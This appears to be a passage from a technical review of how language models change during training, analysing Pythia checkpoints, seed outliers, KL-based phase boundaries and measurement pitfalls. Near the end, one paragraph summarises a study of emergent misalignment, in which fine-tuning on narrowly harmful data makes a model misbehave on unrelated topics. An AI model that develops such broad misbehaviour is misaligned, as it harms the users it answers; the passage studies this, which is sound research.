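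To exclude odd texts, Kishino and colleagues removed the 300 whose log-likelihood changed most between any two consecutive checkpoints after the warm-up, in any size of Pythia. The largest change was for a meaningless string that repeated "28a" and zeros. They stopped at 300 because removing more made little further difference to the KL curves. They also raised the lowest 2 percent of log-likelihoods to a common floor.

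This filter is reasonable for measuring typical distances but risky for finding phases. It removes the texts on which models changed most abruptly between checkpoints, on the assumption that models change smoothly. If a model suddenly learned to handle a rare kind of text, the filter could remove the texts that show this. A study of phases should therefore include curves with and without the filter.

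### Checking the files

Public checkpoints can be damaged, missing or wrongly labelled. Hashes help to find such errors. A hash is a short string computed from all the bytes of a file, so identical files have the same hash and changing a single byte gives a different one. Training changes the weights at every step, so two checkpoints thousands of steps apart should never have the same hash.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, September 2026) reported that this check had exposed a fault in a public copy of Pythia-2.8B, where files labelled with different steps contained identical weights. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* (Li, February 2026) had already traced the problem through five generations of repositories. In one older repository, every checkpoint is a copy of the final one.

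Li found two faults in the current repository, pythia-2.8b, which stores the weights in several file formats. In two of the formats, the weights are the same at every step and almost match the final checkpoint of a sister model, which EleutherAI trained on a version of the Pile without duplicate documents. The third format, which splits the weights over several files, contains copies of the sister model's checkpoints.

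Anyone who loaded the first two formats would soon notice the error, because the distance between all checkpoints would be zero. The third format is more dangerous because it gives a normal-looking curve for the wrong run. Detecting this error requires comparing the run's hashes with those of the sister model. Comparing hashes within the run wouldn't reveal it, since each step has different weights.

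Kishino and colleagues list pythia-2.8b among their models. The weights they loaded changed between checkpoints, so they did not use the frozen files. But their curve for this size doesn't show whether they used pythia-2.8b or its sister model, because either could produce a normal-looking curve.

Hashes can't detect weights that are almost the same, or weights that are damaged but unique. To find these, one can compute the distance between every pair of checkpoints and arrange the results in a matrix. In a healthy run, the distances are small near the diagonal, where the steps are close together, and grow away from it. Near-copies appear as a block of values close to zero. If the matrix includes other runs, a checkpoint that came from one of them by mistake will be unusually close to that run's checkpoints.

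A damaged checkpoint is far from all the others, including its neighbours. Kishino and colleagues found one at step 116,000 of Pythia-1B, where the weights were abnormally far from those at steps 115,000 and 117,000. They suspected that the file had not saved properly and left it out. The distance between the two neighbours can help confirm this. If they are about as close as other checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, the file is probably at fault, whereas a lasting jump in training would leave them far apart.

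Missing checkpoints can distort a curve. When Kishino and colleagues did their study, three checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter runs were unavailable: step 111,000 of seed 2, step 88,000 of seed 6 and step 40,000 of seed 9. If a script skips a missing file, it compares checkpoints 2,000 steps apart instead of 1,000, and the larger difference can look like a burst of change. In a comparison between seeds, the average at that step covers fewer pairs, so it can rise or fall even if no run has changed.

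Labels can also be misleading even when the files are sound. According to the model card for *Pythia-6.9B*, EleutherAI retrained the whole suite to fix inconsistent settings, renamed the models in January 2023 and left the old versions online. In the old version, some sizes, including 410M, used batches of 4 million tokens instead of 2 million, so they had trained on twice as much text by step 1,000. Seed labels also need checking, since some PolyPythia runs that were meant to vary only the starting weights are mislabelled.

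### Runs that went wrong

Training can go wrong in a run even when its files are intact. To find outlier runs, Van der Wal and colleagues compared the final accuracy of the ten runs of each model size on four benchmarks, and marked any run more than two standard deviations from the average on any benchmark. They found only two, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, which were also the only runs in which they saw loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss).

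This rule can easily miss a bad run, because bad runs increase the standard deviation. Two runs out of ten can never both be more than two standard deviations below the average on the same benchmark, however badly they do. Measuring each run's distance from the median, relative to the typical distance, would be more reliable.

The KL divergence between final checkpoints identifies the same bad runs without any benchmarks. Kishino and colleagues found that seeds 3 and 4 were much further from the other seeds than the others were from one another, and dropped both runs. Among the remaining runs, the divergence averaged 0.12 bits per byte with a standard deviation of only 0.007, so a bad run is easy to spot.

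Such runs are worth dropping mainly because they can dominate an average. Two bad runs out of ten affect 17 of the 45 pairs. Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so seed 3 affects four of their ten pairs at 410M. If normal pairs had a divergence of 0.1 and pairs with seed 3 had 0.5, the average would be 0.26, which is typical of neither group. The outlier probably weakens the evidence for their conclusion that larger models grow more alike late in training, since it makes their largest model look less consistent.

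On the other hand, cross-seed divergence is supposed to measure how much chance affects training, and loss spikes can happen by chance. Dropping two of ten runs makes training look more predictable than it was. It is also circular to remove runs because their divergence is large and then report that the divergence between seeds is small. The case for removing seeds 3 and 4 is fairly strong because they are also outliers in loss and benchmark scores.

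The public runs may already be selected for having gone well, since at least one replaced a run that failed. According to a copy of the Pythia documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, EleutherAI trained the 1-billion-parameter model in a different number format from the rest because the usual format led to a loss spike late in training.

One possible compromise is to keep an outlier run only up to its loss spike, but the run may already be abnormal before then. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted a statistical model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five states based on its weights. Seeds 3 and 4 left the usual sequence of states long before their benchmark scores fell. The steps at which the other eight runs at this size changed state also varied far more than at smaller sizes.

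It is safest to report the curves with and without the outlier runs, and to choose the rule for excluding them before looking at the phases. If a boundary appears in both versions, the choice doesn't matter. If it appears only when the outliers, seeds 3 and 4, are included, it probably reflects two failed runs rather than a phase that models of this size normally go through.

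## Comparing runs that differ only in seed

Over the four phases that Fehlauer and colleagues identified, Pythia runs with different seeds first become more similar, then diverge, and later, at least in the larger models, slowly converge again.

### The procedure

Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They did not use all ten seeds because their computing power was limited. From each run they took the checkpoints at step 0, at the powers of two from 1 to 512, and at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 128,000, for a total of 19 per run and 475 overall.

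They ran every checkpoint on the same 4,662 contexts and computed its full next-token distribution for each. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so one checkpoint yields about 230 million probabilities. At each model size and training step, the five runs form ten pairs. The convergence conv(c) in a context c is the negative of the average KL divergence over these pairs. The expected convergence is the average of conv(c) over all the contexts. Plotting it against the training step gives one curve per model size.

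The minus sign can be confusing, and the paper is inconsistent about it. It describes the late increase in similarity as a "downward trend", and its list of sample tokens has a column headed "KL" that contains negative numbers, although KL divergence can't be negative.

The two published versions of the paper by Fehlauer and colleagues contradict each other. In the conference version, the smallest models end training with "higher" expected convergence than they began with, which would mean that the runs ended up more alike, yet the conclusion in the same sentence is that they do not converge. The preprint has "similar" instead of "higher", which fits that conclusion better. The convergence of frequent tokens also settles at a "relatively high" value in the preprint but a "relatively small" one in the conference version. The preprint seems to be the later text, since it cites a paper that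 the conference version does not. Cross-seed divergence, which falls when runs grow more alike, is easier to think about.

### The four phases

| Phase | Steps | Divergence between runs | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to about 16 | Hardly changes | Nearly the same probability for every token |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Falls steeply | Increasingly the unigram distribution |
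| Sharp divergence | 256 to about 2,000 | Rises steeply | Less and less the unigram distribution, as they start to use context |
| Slow reconvergence | From about 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models, levels off in the smallest | Distributions that depend on context and gradually settle |

The third column defines the phases. The fourth comes largely from a separate measurement, in which Fehlauer and colleagues tracked each model's distance from the uniform and unigram distributions. They plot these distances without giving values. All the models start close to the uniform distribution, shift towards the unigram distribution between steps 16 and 256, and begin to move away from it at about the step where the runs start to move apart.

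A simple calculation explains why untrained runs are close together but not identical. A model computes a score for each token, then converts the scores to probabilities. If an untrained model's scores are independent, normally distributed random numbers with variance v, and the vocabulary is large, the model's KL divergence from the uniform distribution is v/2 and the divergence between two such models is v. Two untrained runs should therefore be about twice as far from each other as each is from uniform. If v is 0.1, for example, the runs are 0.1 nats from each other and 0.05 nats from uniform. These distances stay almost constant up to step 16, perhaps because the first updates of the warm-up are so small.

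By step 256, the runs are closer together than they were before training. The unigram distribution is a property of the corpus, so all the runs move towards the same one. KL divergence also weights each token by its probability, which probably reduces the measured distance further. Once a model has learned token frequencies, a few thousand common tokens account for most of its probability, and their frequencies are the easiest to learn. The random differences that remain in the scores of rare tokens then add very little to the divergence.

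The third phase is harder to explain. The corpus has only one unigram distribution, but there are many ways to start using context, and Fehlauer and colleagues infer that models trained with different seeds at first do so in different ways. The fourth phase begins at about the time induction heads appear. These are parts of the network that continue patterns from earlier in the text. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that they may stabilize training, but so far the only evidence is the timing.

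Model size matters most in the fourth phase, when the runs of larger models converge again faster. In the smallest models, the divergence mostly levels off after step 2,000, and the runs end training about as far apart as they began. Fehlauer and colleagues conclude that a model may need to be a certain size to learn a stable distribution.

Small models trained from different seeds must still learn a good deal in common to end up only as far apart as they were before training. Their predictions become much sharper during training, so they could easily have moved much further apart.

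Small models may also fail to reconverge because each run deteriorates in its own way late in training, which could cancel out any tendency to become more alike. Van der Wal and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M, and fell most in the smallest models. They connect this to saturation, a known problem in which a model's internal representations have too few dimensions for the variety of outputs it has to produce.

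### How runs can move apart while improving

For example, suppose there are only two possible tokens, and in some context the first follows 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent. The true distribution is then (0.8, 0.2).

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Run A's prediction | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.65, 0.35) |
| Run B's prediction | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.92, 0.08) |
| KL from the truth to run A | 0.193 | 0.054 |
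| KL from the truth to run B | 0.193 | 0.071 |
| KL from run A to run B | 0 | 0.291 |

Both runs have improved a lot. The expected loss, which is the entropy of the true distribution (0.500 nats) plus the KL divergence from it, has fallen from 0.693 to 0.555 for run A and to 0.572 for run B. But run A has not yet moved far enough and run B has moved too far, so they are on opposite sides of the true distribution. The divergence between them has risen from zero to 0.291 nats, or 0.246 when averaged over both orders.

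Two runs can't keep moving apart indefinitely if both keep approaching the true distribution. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two distributions is at most the square root of half their KL divergence in nats. The total variation distance between two runs is also at most the sum of their distances from the true distribution, so their KL divergences from it limit how far apart they can be. In the example, this limit drops from 0.62 to 0.35 while the actual total variation rises from 0 to 0.27. If both runs came within 0.005 nats of the true distribution, the total variation between them could not exceed 0.1.

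This suggests that size has an effect because larger models get closer to the true distribution, which limits how much their runs can differ. The limit is too loose to predict when reconvergence should start, and real models may never get close enough for it to matter much. Still, we would expect some late reconvergence from any models that improve enough, with or without induction heads.

### What the average conceals

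The overall curve averages over tokens that behave very differently. To separate them, Fehlauer and colleagues grouped the contexts by the frequency and part of speech of the token that actually came next, and by its surprisal at the end of training. The divergence in each group still covers the whole next-token distribution, so a high divergence for nouns means that the runs disagree where the text continues with a noun. They may disagree about which noun comes next, or about whether a noun comes next at all.

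Up to about step 256, all the groups follow nearly the same curve. This is expected because a model that ignores context makes the same prediction everywhere, so the divergence between two such models can't depend on what comes next. It also explains why the divergence varies so little between contexts during the first two phases.

Once the models start to use context, the divergence between runs begins to vary with the frequency of the next token. It rises only a little and then settles when that token is frequent, but rises steeply when it is rare, leaving the runs further apart at the end of training than at initialization. Loss falls almost steadily in every frequency group, so the growing divergence on rare tokens is not caused by the runs getting worse at predicting them.

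The runs also diverge more before content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) than before function words, such as determiners, pronouns and prepositions, and they end further apart on content words. In the 410-million-parameter models, singular nouns, plural nouns and proper names are about equally difficult, and the runs end no closer on them than they started. The runs generally converge more on verbs. They converge more on past-tense, third-person singular and base forms than on participles, perhaps because those forms are easier to predict from the context.

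These categories are approximate because a part-of-speech tagger labels whole words, and Pythia's tokens are often fragments. Fehlauer and colleagues gave each token the tag that covered most of its characters and left out tokens without a clear tag. The last fragment of a long noun therefore counts as a noun, even though the earlier fragments may make it almost certain.

Runs agree strongly on tokens that have very low surprisal at the end of training, but this is nearly inevitable, because if two runs both give a token a probability of at least 0.9, their total variation distance can't exceed 0.1. It is more interesting that tokens with final surprisals anywhere from 1 bit to more than 8 bits have similar curves, which means that runs don't necessarily disagree more on tokens that are very hard to predict.

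Because function words are usually frequent, the splits alone can't show whether frequency or part of speech matters more. To consider them together, Fehlauer and colleagues fitted a linear regression at each step:

conv(c) ≈ α log(frequency of the next token) + β(its part of speech) + γ(part of speech of the previous token) + δ(model size).

The frequency coefficient α is close to zero at first and rises to about 0.05 from around step 256. If the logarithm is natural and the other variables are the same, a token that is a thousand times as frequent as another then has a divergence about 0.35 lower. This is a large effect, since tokens in the middle of the paper's sample list have a divergence of about 0.41. The list doesn't state the model size or the step, but 0.41 is plausible for trained models. The 0.12 bits per byte that Kishino and colleagues measured between healthy 410M runs is about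 0.33 nats per token if a token averages four bytes.

The paper is unclear about how it counts frequency. The main text refers to counts from the Pile's validation set, but the appendix refers to counts from the study's own dataset of contexts. If the appendix is right, the frequencies of rare tokens are very rough, since a token that occurs once among 4,662 could easily have occurred three times or not at all. That noise would probably weaken the measured effect of frequency. The model-size coefficients are unstable early in training. Later, larger sizes raise convergence and smaller sizes lower it, as in the overall curves.

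The overall curve can stay flat even when the divergence changes for every group of tokens. Suppose 60 percent of tokens are common, 40 percent are rare, and the divergence starts at 0.3 for both. If it falls to 0.1 for the common tokens and rises to 0.6 for the rare ones, the average is still 0.3. This may well be what happens when the smallest models end up about as far apart as they began. The average also depends on the mix of tokens in the test text, so a sample with more names and technical terms would make the same runs look less alike.

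### Checks on other tasks and models

Fehlauer and colleagues also measured how much the runs diverge on BLiMP's pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. This divergence broadly follows the same four phases.

This shows that the pattern does not depend on one small sample of tokens from the Pile. The early agreement, however, has little to do with grammar. A model that has learned only word frequencies will favor "The dogs bark" or "The dogs barks" depending on which verb form is more common. Every run that has learned these frequencies will therefore favor the same sentence, whether or not it is grammatical. The test also uses the same suite of models, so it can't show whether the phases occur outside Pythia.

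Multiple-choice benchmarks offer another comparison. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of each PolyPythia run with those of seed 0 at the same size, using Cohen's kappa. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement between runs peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until the end of training. If chance alone would produce 25 percent agreement, two runs give the same answer to about 78 percent of the questions at a kappa of 0.7 and about 63 percent at 0.5.

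The rise and fall resemble the second and third phases, though the peak comes later than step 256. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the peak is an artefact, because all the models may at first choose the same wrong answer by default. There is no sign of the fourth phase. This is compatible with the KL curves, since two runs can move closer in probability without changing which answer they rank first. For example, if one run's probability for an answer falls from 0.8 to 0.6 while the other's stays at 0.4, the runs are closer but may still give different answers. So slow reconvergence need not make models noticeably more consistent in use.

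The only check outside Pythia uses MultiBERT. BERT models predict a masked word from the text on both sides of it, so finding the same phases in them would suggest that the phases do not depend on predicting text from left to right. Fehlauer and colleagues report that the MultiBERT runs diverge sharply and then slowly reconverge, as in Pythia.

However, MultiBERT has no checkpoints between steps 0 and 20,000, so it can't be used to check the first two phases and provides little evidence about the third. If runs are further apart at step 20,000 than at step 0, they may have grown alike and then separated, or they may have moved apart from the start, and two checkpoints aren't enough to tell which. BERT's batches are also much smaller than Pythia's, so the step numbers don't correspond. The check provides reasonable support for slow reconvergence in a second kind of model, but the evidence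 for a turning point at step 256 comes only from Pythia.

### How much seed 3 could matter

Seed 3, the outlier among the five runs at 410M, belongs to four of the ten pairs. If the average divergence is a among the six normal pairs and b among the four pairs with seed 3, the estimate for this size is

0.6a + 0.4b.

If seed 3 is twice as far from the other runs as they are from one another, the estimate is 40 percent too high, and if it is five times as far, 160 percent too high. Even the smaller error would be much larger than the normal variation between pairs, which is about 6 percent among the runs that Kishino and colleagues kept.

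The first three phases are probably not artifacts of an outlier seed. They end by about step 2,000, and they also appear at the four smaller model sizes, where van der Wal and colleagues found no outliers.

The fourth phase is more exposed, though removing seed 3 should only strengthen the claim that larger models end up more consistent.

The claim that larger models reconverge faster is less certain because it depends on the slope of the curve. An outlier like seed 3 can hide reconvergence or exaggerate it, depending on when the run went wrong and how far it recovered. Suppose that the divergence among normal pairs falls from 0.20 to 0.12. If the divergence of the seed 3 pairs rises from 0.20 to 0.50 over the same period, the average over all pairs rises from 0.20 to 0.27, which hides the reconvergence. But if seed 3 has a loss spike early in this period and then partly recovers, the divergence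 of its pairs might fall from 0.80 to 0.50. The average would then fall from 0.44 to 0.27, about twice the drop among the normal pairs.

Seed 3 may also distort the detailed results for nouns and verbs, because they come only from the 410M models. The runs end no closer on nouns than they began, but seed 3 inflates the late divergence and probably doesn't affect the early one. Without seed 3, the runs might converge on nouns. The contrast between function words and content words is more reliable, since a bad run should increase the divergence on both, though not necessarily by the same amount. In the regression, seed 3 would mainly distort the late coefficient for the largest model size.

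Neither version of the paper by Fehlauer and colleagues mentions that seed 3 is an outlier, although both cite the study by van der Wal and colleagues that identified it as one. As of February 2026, the ACL Anthology, which hosts the conference version, listed no erratum for it.

Leaving out one seed at a time and recomputing the average is a simple test of each seed's influence. If normal pairs had a divergence of 0.1 and pairs with seed 3 had 0.5, the average would be 0.1 without seed 3 and 0.3 without any other seed. Using all eight healthy runs at 410M, which form 28 pairs, would be better still. Their checkpoints are public, so this would require no new training.

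## Comparing successive checkpoints of one run

Comparing seeds requires several runs of the same model, and developers of large models rarely train more than one. A single run is enough to measure how much the predictions change from one checkpoint to the next. If they change quickly around some step and slowly before and after it, that step may be a boundary between phases.

### Pooling the checkpoints around a step

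Arnold and colleagues adapted their method from physics, where researchers use it to find phase transitions without knowing in advance which property of a system will change. A physicist can find the boiling point of water by tracking its density, but for an unfamiliar system it may be unclear what to track. The physicist can instead pick several trial temperatures and test how well a classifier can tell samples taken just below each one from samples taken just above it. A transition is most likely at the temperature where the classifier does best.

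For a language model in training, the samples are texts and the training step takes the place of temperature. (The paper calls steps "epochs".) The procedure is as follows:

1. Give every checkpoint the same prompt and have it write many short continuations.
2. Pick a candidate step halfway between two checkpoints. Pool the L checkpoints before it, and pool the L checkpoints after it.
3. Run each continuation through all 2L checkpoints to find its probability under each one, and average these probabilities within each pool.
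4. Compute the dissimilarity of the two pools, then repeat for the next candidate step. Local maxima of the resulting curve are candidate boundaries.

Let p(x) be the average probability of a continuation x in the earlier pool and q(x) its average probability in the later pool. An ideal classifier, which knows both distributions exactly, would give x a probability of p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) of coming from the earlier pool. Let c(x) be the probability that it gives to the pool x actually came from. The linear score is

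D = average of 2c(x) − 1,

with half of the texts from each pool. Writing out the average gives the formula for linear dissimilarity introduced earlier.

If the pools are identical, c(x) is always one half and D is 0. If they have no texts in common, c(x) is always 1 and so is D. In general, the classifier gives the correct pool an average probability of (1 + D)/2. For the three-token distributions used earlier, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), D is 0.043 and the average is 52 percent. A classifier that picks the more likely pool would be right 60 percent of the time, because its accuracy depends on total variation, which is 0.2. D can therefore be low even when the difference is fairly easy to detect.

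The linear score needs relatively few samples because each text contributes a number between −1 and 1. With L = 1 and 1,536 texts from each checkpoint, the standard error is at most 0.018. Jensen-Shannon divergence uses the logarithm of c(x), which has no lower limit, so a few texts can shift its estimate much more.

When L = 1 and the two checkpoints are very close together, the score has a simple limit. If δ is the number of steps between them, then

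D ≈ ¼ F(t) δ²,

where F(t) is the Fisher information, the average over texts of the squared rate at which log P(x) changes with the step. KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence have the same limit with different constants (½ and ⅛), so for close enough checkpoints these measures all give curves of the same shape. The limit assumes that the predictions change smoothly over the gap, which turns out to be a poor assumption for Pythia's checkpoints late in training.

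### Results for Pythia

Arnold and colleagues used Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Their prompts were 20 random passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and seven very short prompts: an empty one, "0", "1", "I", "You", "?" and "!". For each prompt, they sampled 1,536 continuations of ten tokens from every checkpoint. A full Pythia run has 144 checkpoints at this spacing, which makes about 221,000 continuations per prompt. They don't state which model size they used, but they mention layers numbered up to 5, which suggests the 70-million-parameter model, which has six layers.

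With L = 6, the curves for both sets of prompts peak near the start of training and again near step 80,000. With L = 1, the average for the short prompts has clear peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000, while the response is weaker for the longer web passages.

The peak near the start indicates that predictions change most early in training, but not how many early phases there are. The first candidate with six checkpoints on either side is step 5,500, and the pool before it runs from the untrained model to step 5,000. That pool contains both of the turning points that Fehlauer and colleagues found, at about steps 256 and 2,000.

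The researchers also applied the score to the model's weights. For each layer, they compared 10,000-bin histograms of the attention weights, which control how the model draws on earlier tokens. Reordering the units doesn't change a histogram, so this avoids the reordering problem, but it also misses any change that rearranges the weights without altering their overall distribution. The weights changed rapidly near step 20,000 in layer 5, near 40,000 in layer 3, and near 50,000 and 80,000 in layer 4.

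Three of these steps match peaks in the outputs, but the change near step 50,000 matches none of them. Arnold and colleagues leave open whether the changes in the weights and the output peaks are connected. Their results come from one run, and the error bars show only variation between prompts, so another seed might have its peaks at other steps. Some peaks appeared only for certain prompts, which could mean the model learns different kinds of behaviour at different times.

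### Spikes from a single checkpoint

At each of the three peaks at L = 1, the outputs of a single checkpoint differ sharply from those before it, and the next checkpoint returns to the earlier behaviour or close to it. These peaks are not phase boundaries, because a boundary separates two stretches of training that differ, and the stretches before and after each peak are nearly the same.

Arnold and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the checkpoints immediately before and after each suspect one. Suppose a model can answer a prompt with only A or B, and consider its probability of answering A:

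| | Before | Suspect checkpoint | After | Score, before to suspect | Score, suspect to after | Score, before to after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Lasting change | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |

Both rows begin with the same jump. Only the last column, which skips the suspect checkpoint, shows whether the change lasted.

Larger pools reduce the effect of such outliers. With L = 6, a pool that contains the outlier and five normal checkpoints has an average probability of 0.567 for A, and its score against a normal pool is 0.0045. A lasting change still gives a score of 0.19. However, larger pools also lower the resolution. A lasting change now raises the score at candidates up to 5,000 steps away, so two boundaries a few thousand steps apart could merge into one peak.

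The peak near step 80,000 is harder to judge because it appears at both settings. The odd checkpoint could still produce a score of about 0.09 at L = 6 if it wrote texts that its neighbours would almost never write, so it might account for some of the later peak in the pooled curve. Recomputing the curve without that checkpoint would answer this, but the paper doesn't report doing so. Until someone does, the case for a boundary near step 80,000 is weak.

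Comparing checkpoints across a spike also can't identify its cause. The checkpoint file may be damaged, as Kishino and colleagues suspected of step 116,000 in Pythia-1B, or training may have briefly gone wrong and recovered before the next save. The training loss around that step could help distinguish the two, since a damaged file wouldn't affect it.

### KL divergence over 1,000 steps

Kishino and colleagues compared checkpoints without generating any text, using log-likelihood vectors for five Pythia sizes from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

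The divergence between successive checkpoints is typically 0.05 to 0.1 bits per byte early in training and 0.01 to 0.05 later, as mentioned earlier, but most of the late values are near the bottom of the later range. The median is 0.067 over the first 50,000 steps and 0.011 over the last 50,000. For the 410-million-parameter model, the divergence is 0.069 between steps 10,000 and 11,000, 0.053 between 50,000 and 51,000, and 0.023 between 100,000 and 101,000. The 0.069 is more than half the divergence between finished models with different seeds, about 0.12.

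Some of this decline is expected because Pythia's learning rate falls after warm-up, making each update smaller. A falling divergence therefore isn't enough to show that the model has entered a phase where it has less left to learn.

These curves are not a direct test of the spikes near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Kishino and colleagues did not include the 70-million-parameter model, which the earlier experiment probably used. They also averaged over thousands of texts and removed the 300 with the most abrupt changes, so they could easily miss a spike that affects only the first few tokens after a very short prompt.

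During the warm-up, most of the estimates exceed 10 bits per byte, which is too high to take literally. A model that gives every token in Pythia's vocabulary the same probability needs only about 15.6 bits per token, or roughly 4 bits per byte, to encode ordinary text.

The variance formula can produce such values because it assumes small changes. Its estimate is half the variance, across texts, of the change in log-likelihood, and some of that variance comes from texts having different numbers of tokens. Suppose training lowers the surprisal of every token by exactly 1 nat, and the texts average 250 tokens with a standard deviation of 80. The changes in log-likelihood then have a standard deviation of 80 nats. Half the variance is 3,200 nats, or 4.7 bits per byte, although the average improvement is 250 nats, or 0.37 bits per byte. The warm-up values are therefore good evidence that predictions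 change a lot, but not a reliable measure of how much.

### How the divergence grows with the gap

To describe how far a model moves from a given checkpoint over the next 10,000 steps, Kishino and colleagues fitted the power laws mentioned earlier:

squared distance ∝ (number of steps)^c.

A random walk has c = 1, while steady movement in a straight line has c = 2. For log-likelihood vectors, the squared distance is proportional to the estimated KL divergence, so the exponent c also describes how KL divergence grows with the gap between checkpoints.

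| Pythia size | Exponent for weights | Exponent for outputs | Effect on KL of a gap ten times as long | Average R² of the output fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 1.1 | 0.15 | 1.4 times | 0.85 |
| 1B | 0.83 | 0.20 | 1.6 times | 0.94 |
| 1.4B | 0.91 | 0.21 | 1.6 times | 0.96 |
| 2.8B | 0.90 | 0.26 | 1.8 times | 0.96 |
| 6.9B | 0.92 | 0.33 | 2.1 times | 0.98 |

The exponents are for steps 120,000 to 130,000, while the last column averages the quality of fit over many starting steps. At an exponent of 0.2, checkpoints 10,000 steps apart differ only 1.6 times as much as checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. They would differ 10 times as much at an exponent of 1, and 100 times as much with steady movement in one direction. Early in training, the exponents are higher, about 1.2 for the weights and 0.8 for the outputs, so a gap 10 times as long gives about 6.3 times the output divergence.

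The small-gap limit of the linear score requires an exponent of 2, and late in training Pythia's checkpoints are much too far apart for it to apply. A score between neighbouring checkpoints therefore can't be read as the speed of learning at that step, and different distance measures may give curves of different shapes.

It also means that adding up successive divergences overstates how far a model has moved. If ten successive intervals of 1,000 steps each have a divergence of 0.02, the sum is 0.2, but at an exponent of 0.2 the divergence between the first and last checkpoints is only 0.032. Most of the change in each interval is undone or replaced by later changes.

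A simple explanation would be that each checkpoint's predictions include a temporary component that depends on the most recent batches of text. Any two checkpoints would then differ by a roughly fixed amount, however close together they are, plus a lasting drift that grows slowly with the gap between them. If the drift added 7 percent of the fixed amount every 1,000 steps, the divergence would grow 1.6-fold between gaps of 1,000 and 10,000 steps, as it does under a power law with an exponent of 0.2. But at a gap of 100,000 steps, the power law gives 2.5 times the divergence at 1,000 steps, while the fixed amount plus drift gives 7.5 times. Extending the power law beyond the fitted range, which ends at 10,000 steps, is therefore risky.

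Kishino and colleagues repeated the analysis with exponentiated coordinates to check whether the low exponents came from using logarithms. The exponents changed by at most 0.01. However, each fit still had only about ten points, and the fit was noticeably worse for the 410-million-parameter model, where R² had a standard deviation of 0.16 across starting steps. They studied only Pythia. An unusual starting checkpoint could also lower an exponent, because it would be about equally far from all later checkpoints.

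### Uneven spacing can create a peak

A curve of successive divergences is easiest to read when the checkpoints are equally spaced. If a single checkpoint is missing late in training, when the exponent is 0.2, doubling the gap from 1,000 to 2,000 steps raises the divergence by only about 15 percent. Early in training, when the exponent is 0.8, the same doubling raises the divergence by 74 percent, which could look like a burst of learning.

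Dividing each divergence by the number of steps between checkpoints doesn't correct for uneven spacing. If divergence grows as the gap raised to the power 0.2, widening the gap from 1,000 to 10,000 steps raises the raw divergence by 58 percent and lowers the divergence per step by 84 percent, even if nothing about the training has changed. Either curve has an apparent boundary at the step where the spacing changes.

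Pythia's early checkpoints are especially awkward to compare because the gap δ between them roughly doubles each time until step 1,000 and then stays at 1,000 steps. If the predictions change smoothly, the score is proportional to F(t)δ², where F(t) is the Fisher information. Suppose F(t) falls in proportion to 1/t. While the gaps double, δ is about equal to t, so the score rises in proportion to t. Once the gaps stop growing, the score falls in proportion to 1/t. The curve therefore peaks between steps 1,000 and 2,000, even though learning slows throughout.

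Real training won't follow this example exactly, but a peak at that point is still suspect, particularly since the warm-up also ends there. One solution is to use checkpoints 1,000 steps apart throughout, which loses the detail at the start. Another is to use checkpoints whose step numbers double throughout, as Fehlauer and colleagues nearly did. The score then measures change per doubling instead of change per 1,000 steps, so its maxima may fall elsewhere. A study can report both scores as long as it doesn't join them into one curve.

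The same number of steps can also involve different amounts of training in different suites. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* uses checkpoints 1,000 steps apart for a small GPT-style model with batches of about 520,000 tokens, so the model trains on only a quarter as much text between checkpoints as Pythia does.

### Maps of a training run

Researchers can draw the whole run as a path instead of plotting one distance at a time. Kishino and colleagues did this with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a flat map. The method preserves neighbourhoods much better than long distances.

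Some of the paths appear to jump in two dimensions but not in three. The late part of the 2.8-billion-parameter run seems to form a spiral. Its period grew when the researchers raised t-SNE's perplexity, which controls how many neighbours the method considers, so they treat the spiral as mainly an artefact of t-SNE. A gap or turn on such a map is therefore a reason to check the actual distances between those checkpoints, not a boundary in itself.

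### Fine-tuning and continued training

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. It suits this method well because researchers can easily repeat it and save checkpoints as often as they like.

Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, studied fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. They looked for rapid changes in the distribution of the model's answers. Another language model graded the answers on properties described in plain English, such as alignment or verbosity, and they estimated how much of the total change each property accounted for. The behaviour changed later in training than the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the model's weights, so using that peak alone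 would have placed the transition too early.

Replacing each text with a label never increases an f-divergence, so we can express a property's contribution as a share of the total. If the score between two pools of answers is 0.4, and drops to 0.1 when a grader reduces every answer to "aligned" or "misaligned", that label captures a quarter of the change. The shares of different properties don't have to add up to 100 percent, because the properties can overlap. For example, if misaligned answers are also shorter, alignment and length partly capture the same change.

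*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) follows models as they are fine-tuned towards different alignment objectives. It measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence between consecutive checkpoints, which it calls "behavioral velocity", and the KL divergence from the initial model. It compares these with changes in the shape of the model's internal activations, particularly the loops they form when plotted as a cloud of points. The reorganisation of these loops peaks and then declines, and the peak comes earlier in larger models. To compare models with different numbers of checkpoints, the study also reports how much of this reorganisation happens in the first third of training, which avoids choosing an exact boundary.

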